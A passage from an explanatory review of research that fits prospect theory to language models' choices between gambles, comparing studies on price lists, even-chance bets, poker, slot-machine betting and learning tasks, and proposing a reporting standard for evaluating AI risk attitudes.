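However, developers built the conversational Olmo-3-7B from an early checkpoint of the reasoning version, so it had already gone through the first stage of reasoning training. It lost the pattern when they trained it to converse. This suggests that whether a model works through a problem before it answers matters at least as much as what it has learned about mathematics. GPT-4o provides similar evidence. It belongs with the conversational models, but when Liu and colleagues had it reason first, its own choices had a correlation of 0.90 with the higher expected value.

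A direct test would compare a single conversational model's immediate answers with those it gives after writing out a calculation. If the answers given after a calculation followed expected value, training would matter mainly because it makes models calculate without being told to.

### A price list that rewards a flat response

As described earlier, Wang and colleagues kept models from calculating expected values. They put Tanaka's 35 pairs to seven models at a temperature of 0.7, and only GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash could reason at all. A fit counted as reliable if its predictions were off by no more than 20 percentage points on average and its R² was at least 0.10:

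| | Curvature (α) | Loss aversion (λ) | Weighting (γ) | Average error (points) | R² | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 33 | 0.09 | No |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 16 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.01 | 3.65 | 5 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 26 | 0.07 | No |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 16 | 0.23 | Yes |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.89 | 12 | 0.21 | Yes |
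| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 13 | 0.23 | Yes |

Estimates of loss aversion (λ) range from 0.01 to 4. These are probably the limits of the search, because several other estimates and intervals in the study stop at exactly these values. A λ of 0.01 would mean that losing $100 hurts about as much as missing out on a few cents. Wang and colleagues take the boundary values for Llama and Qwen2.5-7B as a sign of irregular choices, yet Qwen2.5-7B passes their criteria with the smallest error of all.

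The fitted model's weighting parameter is 3.65, which means that a 10% chance counts as 0.03% and a prize with that chance has practically no influence. In the first row of Series 1, the riskier option U offers a 10% chance of $68, and the model predicts the safer option K in 67% of answers. In the last row, the prize is $1,700 and U is worth $174.50 on average, compared with $19 for K, but the prediction is still 67%.

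These predictions were off by 5 points on average, so Qwen2.5-7B's real answers must have been nearly as flat. Since the safer option was always labelled K, a model that favours that letter whatever the payoffs would produce the same data. CPT could describe such a bias only by making the prizes irrelevant, and the resulting fit met both criteria.

Wang and colleagues measure R² against coin-flipping, so a model that answers K three times out of four, whatever the gambles are, could reach 0.19. *The psychophysics of affect* instead measures R² against a baseline that includes the model's overall rate of gambling, so a constant habit scores zero.

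### What the missing sensitivity parameter does

Wang and colleagues' choice rule has no sensitivity parameter, so a low fitted curvature may partly reflect noise. The payoffs in the price lists are large enough to make this a serious problem. In row 1 of Series 2, the riskier option's expected value is $0.30 higher, and with α and γ set to 1, the rule predicts that the model will choose it 57% of the time. In row 4, the difference is $4.50 and the rule predicts 99%.

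A risk-neutral but noisy model that takes the riskier option in only 70% of answers in row 4 would look risk-averse under this rule. Curvatures between 0.43 and 0.60 for seven very different models may therefore say more about the units and the choice rule than about a shared aversion to risk. (Wang and colleagues call this risk aversion slightly weaker than in people. By their own formula, any curvature below their human benchmark of 0.67 means stronger aversion.)

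The missing parameter also makes the failures hard to interpret. An average error of 33 points for Llama-3.1-8B could mean that the model has no stable values, strongly favors one letter, or gives much more decisive answers than the rule allows. Refitting the published choices with a free β and a term for letter preference would show which. Until then, the study supports the claim that this version of prospect theory fails for two of the seven models, but it is weak evidence about CPT in general.

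### When words replace numbers

In the second half of the study, Wang and colleagues tested whether a model's fitted risk attitude stays the same when chances are given in words instead of numbers. To find out what a word such as "likely" means to a model, they had it choose between a "likely" chance of winning $100 and a numerical chance of winning the same amount, which they varied from 5% to 95%. If the model chose the numerical chance half of the time when it was 65%, they took "likely" to mean 65% to that model.

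Wang and colleagues found the ranking of probability phrases reliable across models, but Qwen2.5-7B is a clear exception. Its estimated probability was 5% for "likely" and 18% for "very unlikely". People in an earlier study put "likely" at 80%. The model's estimate for "likely" could have been lowered by a dislike of vague odds or by a preference for the letter K, which always labeled the option with the stated number. Neither explains why "likely" came out below "very unlikely".

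They then rewrote the price lists with pairs of words whose measured probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, should match the original numbers. The match was often poor. These are the results for the five open models when words replaced the numbers in both options:

| | Words for the 10% chance | Their measured probability | λ with numbers | λ with words | Reliable with numbers? | Reliable with words? |
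|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | very unlikely | 26% | 0.01 | 0.01 | No | Yes |
| Mistral-7B | highly unlikely | 22% | 0.57 | 0.27 | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | somewhat likely | 12% | 0.01 | 4.00 | Yes | No |
| Qwen2.5-14B | very unlikely | 11% | 1.91 | 2.53 | No | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B | somewhat likely | 32% | 1.21 | 1.82 | Yes | No |

When words replaced numbers, both models that had failed passed, and two that had passed failed. Qwen2.5-7B's estimated loss aversion moved from one end of the search range to the other. The probability weighting parameter rose from below 1 to above 1 in Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5-14B, so these models had seemed to overweight small chances but now seemed to underweight them.

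Wang and colleagues conclude that equivalent descriptions lead to different choices. This is a fair reading for Qwen2.5-14B, where the words closely match the numbers they replaced. For Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5-32B, the wording also changed the gamble, because the chance of the largest prizes at least doubled according to the probabilities each model was found to assign to the words. The fit used these new probabilities, so it described a different set of choices. The rewritten option was also strange to read, since Qwen2.5-32B was told that it was "somewhat likely" to win the large prize and "almost certain" to win $5, though only one of the two could happen.

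Researchers can't assume that parameters fitted to a language model's choices in numerical gambles still apply when the prompt describes the chances in words.

### Even chances and the role of ties

*The psychophysics of affect* tested more recent models and let them answer in their usual way. In June 2026, nine models made 90 choices between a gamble and a sure option, in 30 separate runs per model. Every gamble had two equally likely outcomes, with amounts between £0.20 and £12. A third of the choices involved only gains, a third only losses and a third both.

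Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano came close to choosing by expected value. They gambled in 94% to 99.9% of trials when the gamble was worth more on average, and in 0.2% to 10% when it was worth less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed expected value less closely, at 84% and 11%, and Llama-3.1-70B less closely still, at 73% and 21%. GPT-4o-mini gambled more than half the time even when the gamble was worth less. Llama 4 Maverick rarely gambled, and no theory fitted its choices well.

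The study compared prospect theory with expected value and expected utility, each with logistic noise, using BIC to penalise extra parameters. Prospect theory had the best BIC for eight of the nine language models. Its highest R² was 0.81, and it predicted between 73% and 95% of individual choices. Comparing it with rival theories is a stricter test than comparing it with random choice, so the result deserves some weight. However, the version tested included only curvature and loss aversion. Because every gamble had even chances, the study could not measure probability weighting and did not try to.

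Much of prospect theory's advantage over expected value comes from choices where both options are worth the same on average. In these choices, most language models preferred the sure option and gambled in only 11% to 38% of trials, whereas expected value with logistic noise predicts 50%. Prospect theory can fit this preference with a very small change to expected value. At a curvature of 0.99, a 50% chance of £10 is worth £4.97, slightly less than a sure £5 but still well above a sure £4.

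For the sure loss to be chosen in a tie between losses, the loss curvature must be slightly above 1, which is the opposite adjustment. That may be why a version with separate curvatures for gains and losses did best for six language models. In the two that the study examined most closely, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, the two curvatures differed by at most 0.08, and wherever the difference was significant, the loss curvature was higher.

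Estimates of loss aversion (λ) ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 across the nine models. GPT-5-nano's were between 1.005 and 1.04 depending on the format, which is statistically significantly above 1. A rule of declining ties would again be enough to produce these estimates. The smallest ratio of a gain to a smaller loss in the study is 1.11 (£10 against £9, or £2 against £1.80). A model with a curvature of 1 and any λ between 1 and 1.11 would therefore accept a gamble only if the gain is larger than the loss. A model that follows this rule isn't loss-averse in any interesting sense. Kimi K2.5's estimates, from 1.07 to 1.28, could reflect mild loss aversion.

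A second experiment presented the gambles as decisions about whether to buy a stock before a news event. In most conditions, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 picked the higher expected value at least 99% of the time and declined to buy when the expected values were equal. The study does not interpret λ when a fit predicts 98% or more of the choices, because almost any value near 1 would then fit about equally well. Only one condition passed this filter, with a λ of 1.007.

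The same models gave quite different results when they rated how an outcome would feel. When they rated outcomes one at a time, eight of the nine rated gains as feeling stronger than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion, and the exponents fitted to the ratings ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. When GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all outcomes together, their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. A choice rule built from a model's own ratings did not reliably predict its choices better than one built from the amounts of money. An exponent fitted to stated feelings therefore shouldn't be used as a measure of risk attitude, even when it comes from the same model and the same amounts.

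### A preference map without a fit

Zhu and colleagues used the adaptive method described earlier to map the preferences of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct without assuming a formula. Each gamble they used corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners represent receiving $0, $50 or $100 for certain. Expected utility theory values a gamble by summing the utilities of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Gambles of equal value therefore lie on parallel straight lines under that theory, whereas under CPT the lines bend and spread out.

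The Gemma map resembled neither pattern. Zhu and colleagues suggest that theories of human choice may not transfer to language models and that researchers may need new ones. The evidence for this is thin, because they compared the map by eye with a single version of CPT (curvature 0.88, weighting 0.52) and fitted neither theory to the choices. The map is evidence against typical human parameters for this model, but other parameters might have matched it better, and smoothing 3,000 noisy choices can itself bend the lines.

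When Zhu and colleagues asked Gemma for the most it would pay to play each gamble, the resulting map was coarser and visibly different from the one based on its choices. They also gave the smaller Gemma-2-2B four gambles that should reveal the fourfold pattern, and it chose the risky option in all four with a probability of 100%. Their sample prompt lists the risky gamble as option A, so either a preference for risk or a habit of answering A might explain this.

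### Stories, size and human-like answers

Payne tested models on newly written scenarios and found more support for prospect theory. The theory often predicted how models approach risky decisions, including models that reason at length. His main result was that the models, like people, tended to accept more risk when a scenario described losses than when it described gains. This framing effect was far larger in military scenarios than in civilian ones.

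This difference between scenarios is compatible with Ge and colleagues' finding that the reasoning models they tested showed almost no framing effects. Their prompts contained only amounts and probabilities, so the models had little to do except calculate. A military scenario raises considerations that the numbers don't cover, such as the consequences of a defeat, and a model may treat them as part of the payoff. Still, if military and civilian versions of the same decision need different curvatures, no single set of parameters describes the model in general.

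Bini and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. On questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, the advanced large models often gave the rational answer. The result on preferences seems to contradict the finding that reasoning models do not make human-like choices.

However, size and reasoning can have different effects. Ge and colleagues found that larger models tended to resemble both people and the expected-value chooser more than smaller ones did, while reasoning versions were usually a little less human-like than conversational versions. Wang and colleagues also report more regular behaviour in larger models. Small models make many choices that fit no theory, so increasing a model's size can bring it closer to several theories at once. Bini and colleagues drew on experiments originally designed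 to reveal human biases. A larger model may have memorised the published answers better, and its human-like replies would then partly reflect recall.

### Why the same model gets different parameters

Two models appear in the studies of both Ge and Wang, which allows a comparison without differences between models:

| | Curvature (α) | Weighting (γ) |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | | |
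| Ge and colleagues, separate sensitivities | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Ge and colleagues, standard version | 0.58 | 3.59 |
| Wang and colleagues, numbers | 0.43 | 3.65 |
| Wang and colleagues, words in both options | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| **Gemini-2.5-Flash** | | |
| Ge and colleagues, separate sensitivities | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Ge and colleagues, standard version | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Wang and colleagues, numbers | 0.50 | 0.81 |

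Qwen2.5-7B overweights small probabilities in one fit to Ge and colleagues' data and almost ignores them in another. The fit with the standard formula gives a weighting of 3.59, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' estimate, and has the lower error (0.017 against 0.030). For this model, much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from the choice of formula.

The estimates for Gemini-2.5-Flash conflict. Ge and colleagues found it close to risk-neutral under both formulas, whereas Wang and colleagues' estimate implies strong risk aversion. Plausible causes are the fixed sensitivity and the ban on calculating expected values, since choosing by expected value would make the model risk-neutral. The gambles also differ, and Ge and colleagues' interval for this model's curvature is wide, from 0.84 to 3.27, though it still excludes 0.50. The available data can't show how much each of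 these contributes to the difference. Running the 35 pairs on Gemini-2.5-Flash with and without the ban, and estimating the sensitivity, β, rather than fixing it in both fits, would be an inexpensive way to find out.

Across all the studies, models' choices seem to depend most on whether they had the opportunity to calculate. Models that could reason freely about plain numbers mostly followed expected value, both in Ge and colleagues' three pairs and in the even-chance gambles. Models that answered immediately were more likely to be influenced by position, label or wording. The two models that reasoned under a ban fell somewhere in between, but users rarely create that situation.

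The gambles determine which departures from expected value a study could have found. The even-chance gambles can't show probability weighting. Ge and colleagues' pairs can't measure loss aversion because none mixes gains with losses. Only Wang and colleagues' price lists could in principle measure all three parameters, but they contain just seven mixed pairs and always give the safer option the same label.

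The standard of fit explains most of the disagreement between the verdicts:

| | Could models calculate? | Test of prospect theory | Main weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Yes | Correlation and squared error | An expected-value chooser scores perfectly |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Better than coin-flipping, average error of 20 points at most | A flat preference for one label can pass |
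| *The psychophysics of affect* | Yes | Better than simpler theories after a penalty for parameters | A rule for ties can decide the winner |
| Zhu and colleagues | Told to answer with a letter only | Visual comparison of maps | One fixed set of human parameters |

None of these tests measures whether prospect theory predicts choices in new gambles better than expected value with noise and a rule for ties. That comparison is needed for the reasoning models.

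### Which fits show human distortions?

A human-like chooser should have a curvature below 1, a loss aversion above 1 and a weighting below 1. Of the seven language models Wang and colleagues tested, only Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini-2.5-Flash show this pattern with a fit good enough to trust. Qwen2.5-14B also shows the pattern, but it fails the criteria for fit.

Being on the human side of 1 three times is still a weak test. The most distinctive result of probability distortion in people is a taste for long shots. Tversky and Kahneman's students valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, well above its expected value of $5. The formulas turn the various parameter sets into these certainty equivalents:

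| | Curvature (α) | Weighting (γ) | Value of a 5% chance of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman's students | 0.88 | 0.61 | $10 |
| Human benchmark used by Wang and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.685 | $3.84 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.60 | 0.87 | $1.23 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.50 | 0.81 | $0.65 |

Neither model would favor long shots. Wang and colleagues' human benchmark doesn't show that preference either, which shows how much "human-like" depends on the sample and the formula. The two models' low values come mainly from their curvature, and omitting the sensitivity parameter may have lowered the curvature estimate. Price lists with balanced labels, a free β and a separate set of long-shot gambles could establish whether either model distorts probabilities as people do.

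## Using fitted risk attitudes to evaluate AI systems

An evaluator who measures a system's risk attitude on gambles usually wants to predict other decisions, such as how the system will spend a company's money. Accurate predictions on held-out gambles don't show that the measured attitude will predict those decisions, because a gamble states every payoff and probability and ends after one choice, which is rarely true of practical decisions. No one appears to have fitted cumulative prospect theory (CPT) to a current model's choices between gambles and then tested whether the parameters predict its decisions on other tasks. The closest evidence comes from researchers who compared models across several practical tasks or let them bet repeatedly.

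### Does a cautious model stay cautious?

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six language models and 100 people three simulated jobs: flying a drone through wind and obstacles, deciding how urgently patients needed treatment, and dividing money among three assets. In every trial, the participant rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision. The researchers sorted the decisions into five categories, from most cautious to most aggressive.

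A model may make a risky decision because it underestimates the danger, or it may do so despite rating the danger as high. The danger rating helps separate these two cases. Sun and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the average decision category at each danger rating. Their measure of risk attitude is the curve's average height, which can range from 1 to 5. It describes how a model acts given its own danger ratings. It isn't a CPT parameter, because the calculation doesn't use payoffs or probabilities.

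The models' order was the same in triage and investment but different in the drone task:

| Position | Drone | Triage and investment |
|---|---|---|
| Most cautious | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4 |
| Second | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Third | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Fourth | Qwen3 Max | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Fifth | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3 Max |
| Most aggressive | Grok 4 | GPT-5.2 |

Sun and colleagues report that five of the six models rank in the same order in all three tasks, which gives a Kendall's W of 1.00 (on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect agreement) and a p-value of 0.017. But they excluded Grok 4, the one model that did not fit this pattern, after seeing the data. With all six models, W is 0.62 and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.10.

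The agreement is still hard to explain by chance. The triage and investment rankings of the six models are identical, which would happen with two random rankings in only 1 of 720 cases. The drone ranking matches the other two if one model is removed. A random ranking could be made to match by removing one model in 26 of 720 cases.

For an evaluator, however, the exception matters as much as the general pattern. The most cautious of the six models on triage was the most aggressive drone pilot, so an evaluator who wanted a cautious pilot and tested the models only on triage would have chosen the least suitable one.

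The drone measure may be part of the problem. It counts moves up or down as cautious and moves towards the goal as aggressive. But the wind pushes the drone along the row towards or away from the goal, so moving up or down can't correct for it and may mostly show how a model gets around walls. Grok 4 was also the least consistent model in triage. At similar danger ratings, its most common decision category covered 66% of its decisions, compared with at least 91% for every other model.

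The method also assumes that a danger rating of 60 means the same thing whichever model gives it. A model that made the same decisions as another but rated everything 20 points higher would look more aggressive.

Sun and colleagues found that the models' risk attitudes lay close together within a much wider human range. They suggest that training on human feedback averages out human differences. Even without that effect, six models would usually span a narrower range than 100 people, and the comparison included no models trained without human feedback.

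*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a foraging task with predators. Fitted risk preferences had a standard deviation of 0.19 across runs of Llama-3.3-70B and 0.33 across people. But the 0.19 comes from repeated runs of one model, so it doesn't measure how much models differ from one another.

### Poker and the meaning of an aggressive style

In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six newer models play Texas Hold'em poker. They recorded how often each model chose to enter a hand and how often it raised the bet before the first shared cards appeared. When the same model played all six seats at a table, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered 18% to 23%. The differences between models were larger than the variation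 from session to session.

When six different models shared a table, four played much as before. GPT-5.4, already the most aggressive, entered and raised more often, while Gemini, the most cautious, did so less often.

Rong and colleagues call these patterns risk profiles, but a model that enters many hands isn't necessarily risk-seeking. GPT-5.4 may have rated its cards more highly or expected its opponents to fold. Rong and colleagues didn't ask the models how likely they thought they were to win, so beliefs can't be separated from preferences in their data, which is what Sun's danger ratings were meant to make possible.

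Developers also rank differently in the two studies. Anthropic's model was the most cautious of Sun's five consistent models, but in poker it took more risks than the models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. OpenAI's model was the most aggressive in both studies, except that Grok 4 was more aggressive in Sun's drone flights. Both the tasks and the model versions changed, so either could explain the differences.

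Rong and colleagues also tested higher stakes. Each player still started with 1,000 chips, but the larger of the two forced bets rose from 10 chips to 50, 100 and then 200. The share of hands that Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered fell by an average of about 5 percentage points with each increase. GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising, and Gemini hardly changed. A score measured at one level of stakes would have hidden these differences. Rong and colleagues point out that a model that doesn't change may be well calibrated or may be ignoring a signal that should matter.

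### Betting again after a loss

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six mostly small models play a slot machine. Each game started with $100. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so the expected loss was 10 cents per dollar bet (0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.10). Stopping at once would therefore maximise expected winnings, although only some prompts stated the odds.

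In half of the games, every bet was $10. In the other half, the model could choose any stake from $5 to $100. Here are the shares of games that ended in bankruptcy, over 1,600 games per model and betting rule:

| | Fixed $10 bets | Free choice of bet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% |
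| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% |

Some of this difference arises because a player who can stake $100 can lose everything in one round. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a control with three of the models, setting the fixed bet equal to the highest bet allowed under free choice. Averaged over the three models, the bankruptcy rate was still higher under free choice at all four levels tested, by 7 to 45 percentage points.

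Gemini's results at the $70 level suggest why. It bet in every game under both rules, and went bankrupt in 20% of games with fixed bets and 62% with free choice. With free choice, it staked less per round ($48 compared with $65) but played about twice as many rounds. After a first loss, it bet again in 98% of games with free choice and 57% with fixed bets.

Lee and colleagues examined this further with Llama-3.1-8B by adding one freedom at a time:

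| Betting rule | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|
| The game sets a $70 stake | 2% |
| The model picks a stake of up to $70 once and keeps it | 5% |
| The model picks a new stake of up to $70 every round | 85% |
| The model picks a new stake of up to its whole balance | 80% |

Bankruptcies became common only when the model could change its stake during the game. A fit to single gambles could not have shown this, because single gambles don't measure what a chooser does after losing.

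### What a model of single gambles leaves out

CPT can be applied to the slot machine one round at a time, but its prediction depends on the reference point. Suppose a player has lost $30 of the original $100 and considers a $15 bet. A win would bring the balance back to exactly $100, and a loss would reduce it to $55. The table uses Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters and a sensitivity of 0.5:

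| | Counting from the current $70 | Counting from the original $100 |
|---|---|---|
| If the player stops | $0 | −$30 |
| If the player bets | +$30 (30%) or −$15 (70%) | $0 (30%) or −$45 (70%) |
| CPT value of stopping | 0 | −44.9 |
| CPT value of betting | −8.0 | −37.7 |
| Predicted chance of betting | 2% | 97% |

With the same parameters in both columns, someone who accepts each loss and starts counting again from zero almost always stops, while someone who still hopes to break even almost always bets. We can't tell from gambles that treat every choice as separate which reference point a system will use after a loss.

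If the player always measures gains and losses from the current balance, CPT also can't explain why a stake should grow after a loss. Multiplying the stake by a constant multiplies the value of every bet by a common factor, so if one stake is worse than stopping, every other stake is too, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

Goals can shift the reference point too. In a second game, Lee and colleagues offered models a safe exit and three gambles, each with an expected loss of 10%. Asking the models to set their own target increased the average bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. The models also raised their targets during play much more often. The effect was large in the four commercial models, small in Llama and close to zero in Gemma. An instruction to maximise the reward had no clear effect on bankruptcies in this game.

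### Is "addiction" the right word?

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" for behaviour that resembles clinical signs of problem gambling, such as chasing losses and raising one's target. They explicitly do not claim that a model experiences craving or withdrawal. But the data do not fully support the term even as a label for behaviour.

Lee and colleagues' main evidence for loss chasing is that the stake rises as a share of the balance after a loss. After a single loss, this share rose by an average of 58% when bets were freely chosen and 10% when they were fixed. But the calculation counts every fall as zero, so random changes also produce a positive average. As they acknowledge, the share also rises when the balance shrinks, even if the stake stays the same.

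A program that starts with $100, stakes $10 or $20 at random and ignores the results would score 40% after a loss and 17% after a win. The language models scored 58% and 28%. Fixed bets can't control for the effect of random variation because they don't vary. A better control would shuffle each model's stakes and recalculate the score.

Other evidence also points to chasing. Five of the six models wrote more often about recovering losses when they could choose their stakes, and the Llama results show how much chasing depends on being able to revise a stake. However, the keyword rules used to count these statements have not been checked against human judgement. Some prompts also told the models to set a target or suggested that a hidden pattern might exist, so the models may have been continuing a story about a gambler.

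An instruction to maximise expected value reduced the gap between free and fixed betting in every model that showed such a gap. Several small models kept making losing bets when they could choose a new stake each round, which would be reason enough not to let them control a budget without limits. The data do not establish gambling disorder, because a diagnosis in people also requires distress or impairment, and each game here started afresh.

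### Learning the odds from results

When a system has to learn the odds from experience, its choices depend on memory as well as risk attitude. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people choose between two options over 100 rounds. After each round, the participants saw what both options had paid.

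In one task, the safe option always paid 0. The risky option had a 90% chance of paying 1 and otherwise lost 10, for an expected value of −0.1. People chose the risky option 71% of the time and the models 74% to 90%, depending on the model and on how the prompt presented the history. In a second task with the signs of the payoffs reversed, the risky option had a 10% chance of paying 10 and otherwise lost 1. People chose the risky option 28% of the time and the models 14% to 49%.

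The models and people both seemed to give rare outcomes too little weight, so a CPT fit could describe them the same way. With the curvature and loss aversion parameters set to 1, any probability weighting parameter above about 1.05 predicts these preferences. But the round-by-round choices show different processes. A rare outcome strongly affected the models' choices in the next round and had almost no effect in the round after that. People reacted least about three rounds after a rare outcome, then reacted more strongly again.

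The rule of choosing whichever option paid more in the last round matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices on average and 67% of people's. A model following this rule in the first task would choose the risky option 90% of the time without weighing any probabilities, so a γ above 1 fitted to its choices would reflect its reliance on the last round.

Another task shows that a choice proportion can be misleading. One option paid 6 or 0 and the other 9 or 0, and exactly one of them paid out in each round. When the history appeared as an ordinary conversation, the last-round rule predicted all of both models' choices. Yet both chose the better option about half of the time, which on its own would suggest indifference or guessing.

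In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found better learning in five larger models on the Iowa Gambling Task. Players draw cards from four decks and have to discover that the two with the highest immediate rewards lose in the long run. All five models did better than the 120 human players. In the fitted learning model, the language models also relied more on accumulated results than people did, the opposite of the short memory that Horowitz and Plonsky found. The two studies used different models and prompts, so neither result describes language models in general.

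Li and colleagues' second test, the Cambridge Gambling Task, gives players the odds. Players see ten boxes, some red and some blue, guess which colour hides a coin, and stake a share of their points on the guess. People staked about 25% of their points when the split was 6 to 4, and more when the odds were better. The reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90% whatever the split, and their fitted risk attitudes were strongly risk-seeking.

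That label may be misleading. If a correct guess wins as much as a wrong one loses, every bet on the more common colour has a positive expected value, and a risk-neutral player would stake the maximum. These two models may have been maximizing expected value, as reasoning models often do with described gambles.

By contrast, their fits to the Iowa task show more loss aversion than in people. The two parameters come from different theories, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Still, an evaluator who used only one task would call the model bold or unusually sensitive to losses, depending on the task.

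### How easily a risk attitude moves

A prompt can change a fitted risk attitude. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) tested this with the Big Five, the personality traits psychologists use most often. The researchers asked GPT-4o for its certainty equivalent for each gamble and fitted prospect theory to the answers. Without a personality prompt, GPT-4o was close to risk-neutral. Personality prompts made it risk-averse or risk-seeking, and openness to experience had the largest effect, as in studies of people.

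A model could produce this result without having a personality that governs its choices, because plenty of published text describes open people as more adventurous, and the model can draw on that text to answer in character. The results also concern stated values, which may not match the model's choices. The link between personality and risk was less consistent in the older GPT-4-Turbo.

*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports large differences in bet size and length of play when GPT-4.1 played a slot machine as personas from three social backgrounds. But each persona had its own starting balance and goal, either of which could change the sensible bet, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the persona. The model's estimates of the odds settled within a few rounds and hardly changed over 50 rounds of results.

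Researchers can also change a model's bets without changing the prompt, by altering its activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text. Lee and colleagues did this with Llama and Gemma. They sorted rounds by bet size, adjusted for the balance and the round number, and subtracted the average activations in the lowest quarter from those in the highest. Adding this difference during play raised the models' bets, and removing it lowered the average stake by 4% of the balance in Gemma and 5% in Llama.

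A different pattern of activations predicted how aggressively the models would bet, but adding that pattern had no effect on the bets. An internal signal can therefore help monitor risk even when it can't be used to control it. The changes only partly carried over to other games. In Gemma, seven of ten combinations of pattern and game moved as predicted, and the researchers had required eight.

Training can also change how a model chooses between gambles. An earlier stage of reasoning training had produced a near-perfect fit in Olmo-3-7B, but the conversational version lost it. A risk attitude measured on one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

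### A trait of the model, or of the model and its prompt?

It may make sense to speak of a model's risk attitude even if a sentence in the prompt can make a cautious model bold. People also take different risks with their own money than with someone else's, and psychologists still speak of traits when people's ranking from most to least cautious stays roughly the same across situations.

Risk attitudes measured under one prompt are a useful guide to how models compare under another if the change of prompt affects all the models alike. Suppose that, under a plain prompt, model A values a 50% chance of $100 at $45 and model B values it at $49. If a prompt about protecting company money lowers these values to $38 and $42, model A is still the more cautious one, as it was under the plain prompt. But if the values become $44 and $38, model B is more cautious, and relying on the plain measurement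 would have meant picking the wrong model.

Models' risk attitudes sometimes stay stable when the situation changes and sometimes shift. Most poker styles stayed recognisable when the opponents changed, but higher stakes made Claude much more cautious and left Gemini almost unchanged. In Mikaelson and colleagues' experiments, choosing on behalf of a person made only some of the models more cautious.

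Evaluators should therefore treat a risk attitude as a property of the model and its prompt together. This is also more practical, because users encounter a model with a particular prompt, set of tools and history. Measuring the model without these can suggest what to test, but it can't replace testing the complete system.

### A reporting standard

A report on a system's risk attitude should contain enough detail for a reader to repeat the test and to judge what the numbers support:

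- **System and settings:** the exact model version, date, full prompt, tools, temperature and reasoning setting.
- **Fit against baselines:** the prediction error on held-out gambles, next to the errors of a fixed rate of gambling and of expected value with noise and a rule for ties.
- **Intervals:** a range for each parameter, based on resampling whole questions, with a note if any estimate sits at a search limit.
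- **Consistency scores:** the shift in choice proportions with order, label and wording, the share of dominated choices, and the rate at which choices and prices disagree.
- **Response to context:** results at different stakes, after gains and losses, and for money that belongs to someone else. Rong and colleagues recommend similar tests, and add the presence of other models.
- **Transfer test:** predictions for the intended task, written down before the evaluator collects any data from it, and the size of error that would count as failure.

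In the transfer test, the evaluator should also ask the system, in a separate conversation, to estimate the odds. Otherwise a mistaken belief about the odds can look like an appetite for risk.

The last item in the report should be the claim itself. Each result permits a different one:

| Result | Claim it permits |
|---|---|
| CPT predicts no better than a simple baseline | Choice proportions only, with no interpretation of the parameters |
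| CPT predicts held-out gambles better than the baselines | CPT describes this system's choices between similar gambles |
| The fit also holds across orders, labels and wordings | The system has this risk attitude towards described gambles, under this prompt |
| The parameters also predict decisions in the intended task | The risk attitude is a useful guide to that task |
| The developer changes the model, prompt or tools | None of the above until someone repeats the tests |

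None of these results shows that the system computes its choices as CPT does.

### An example: a purchasing agent

Suppose an online shop wants a language model to buy its stock. Supplier A is reliable, and its goods bring a certain profit. Supplier B is cheaper. Its goods bring a profit of $100 if they arrive in time and nothing if they don't. An evaluator first tests the agent on gambles, with these invented results:

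| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| System | One dated model version with the shop's prompt and tools, temperature 1, default reasoning |
| Curvature (α) | 0.60 (0.57 to 0.63) |
| Probability weighting (γ) | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
| Sensitivity (β) | 2.0 (1.8 to 2.2) |
| Average error on 20 held-out gambles | 4 points, against 17 for expected value with noise |
| Shift with order, label and wording | At most 4 points |
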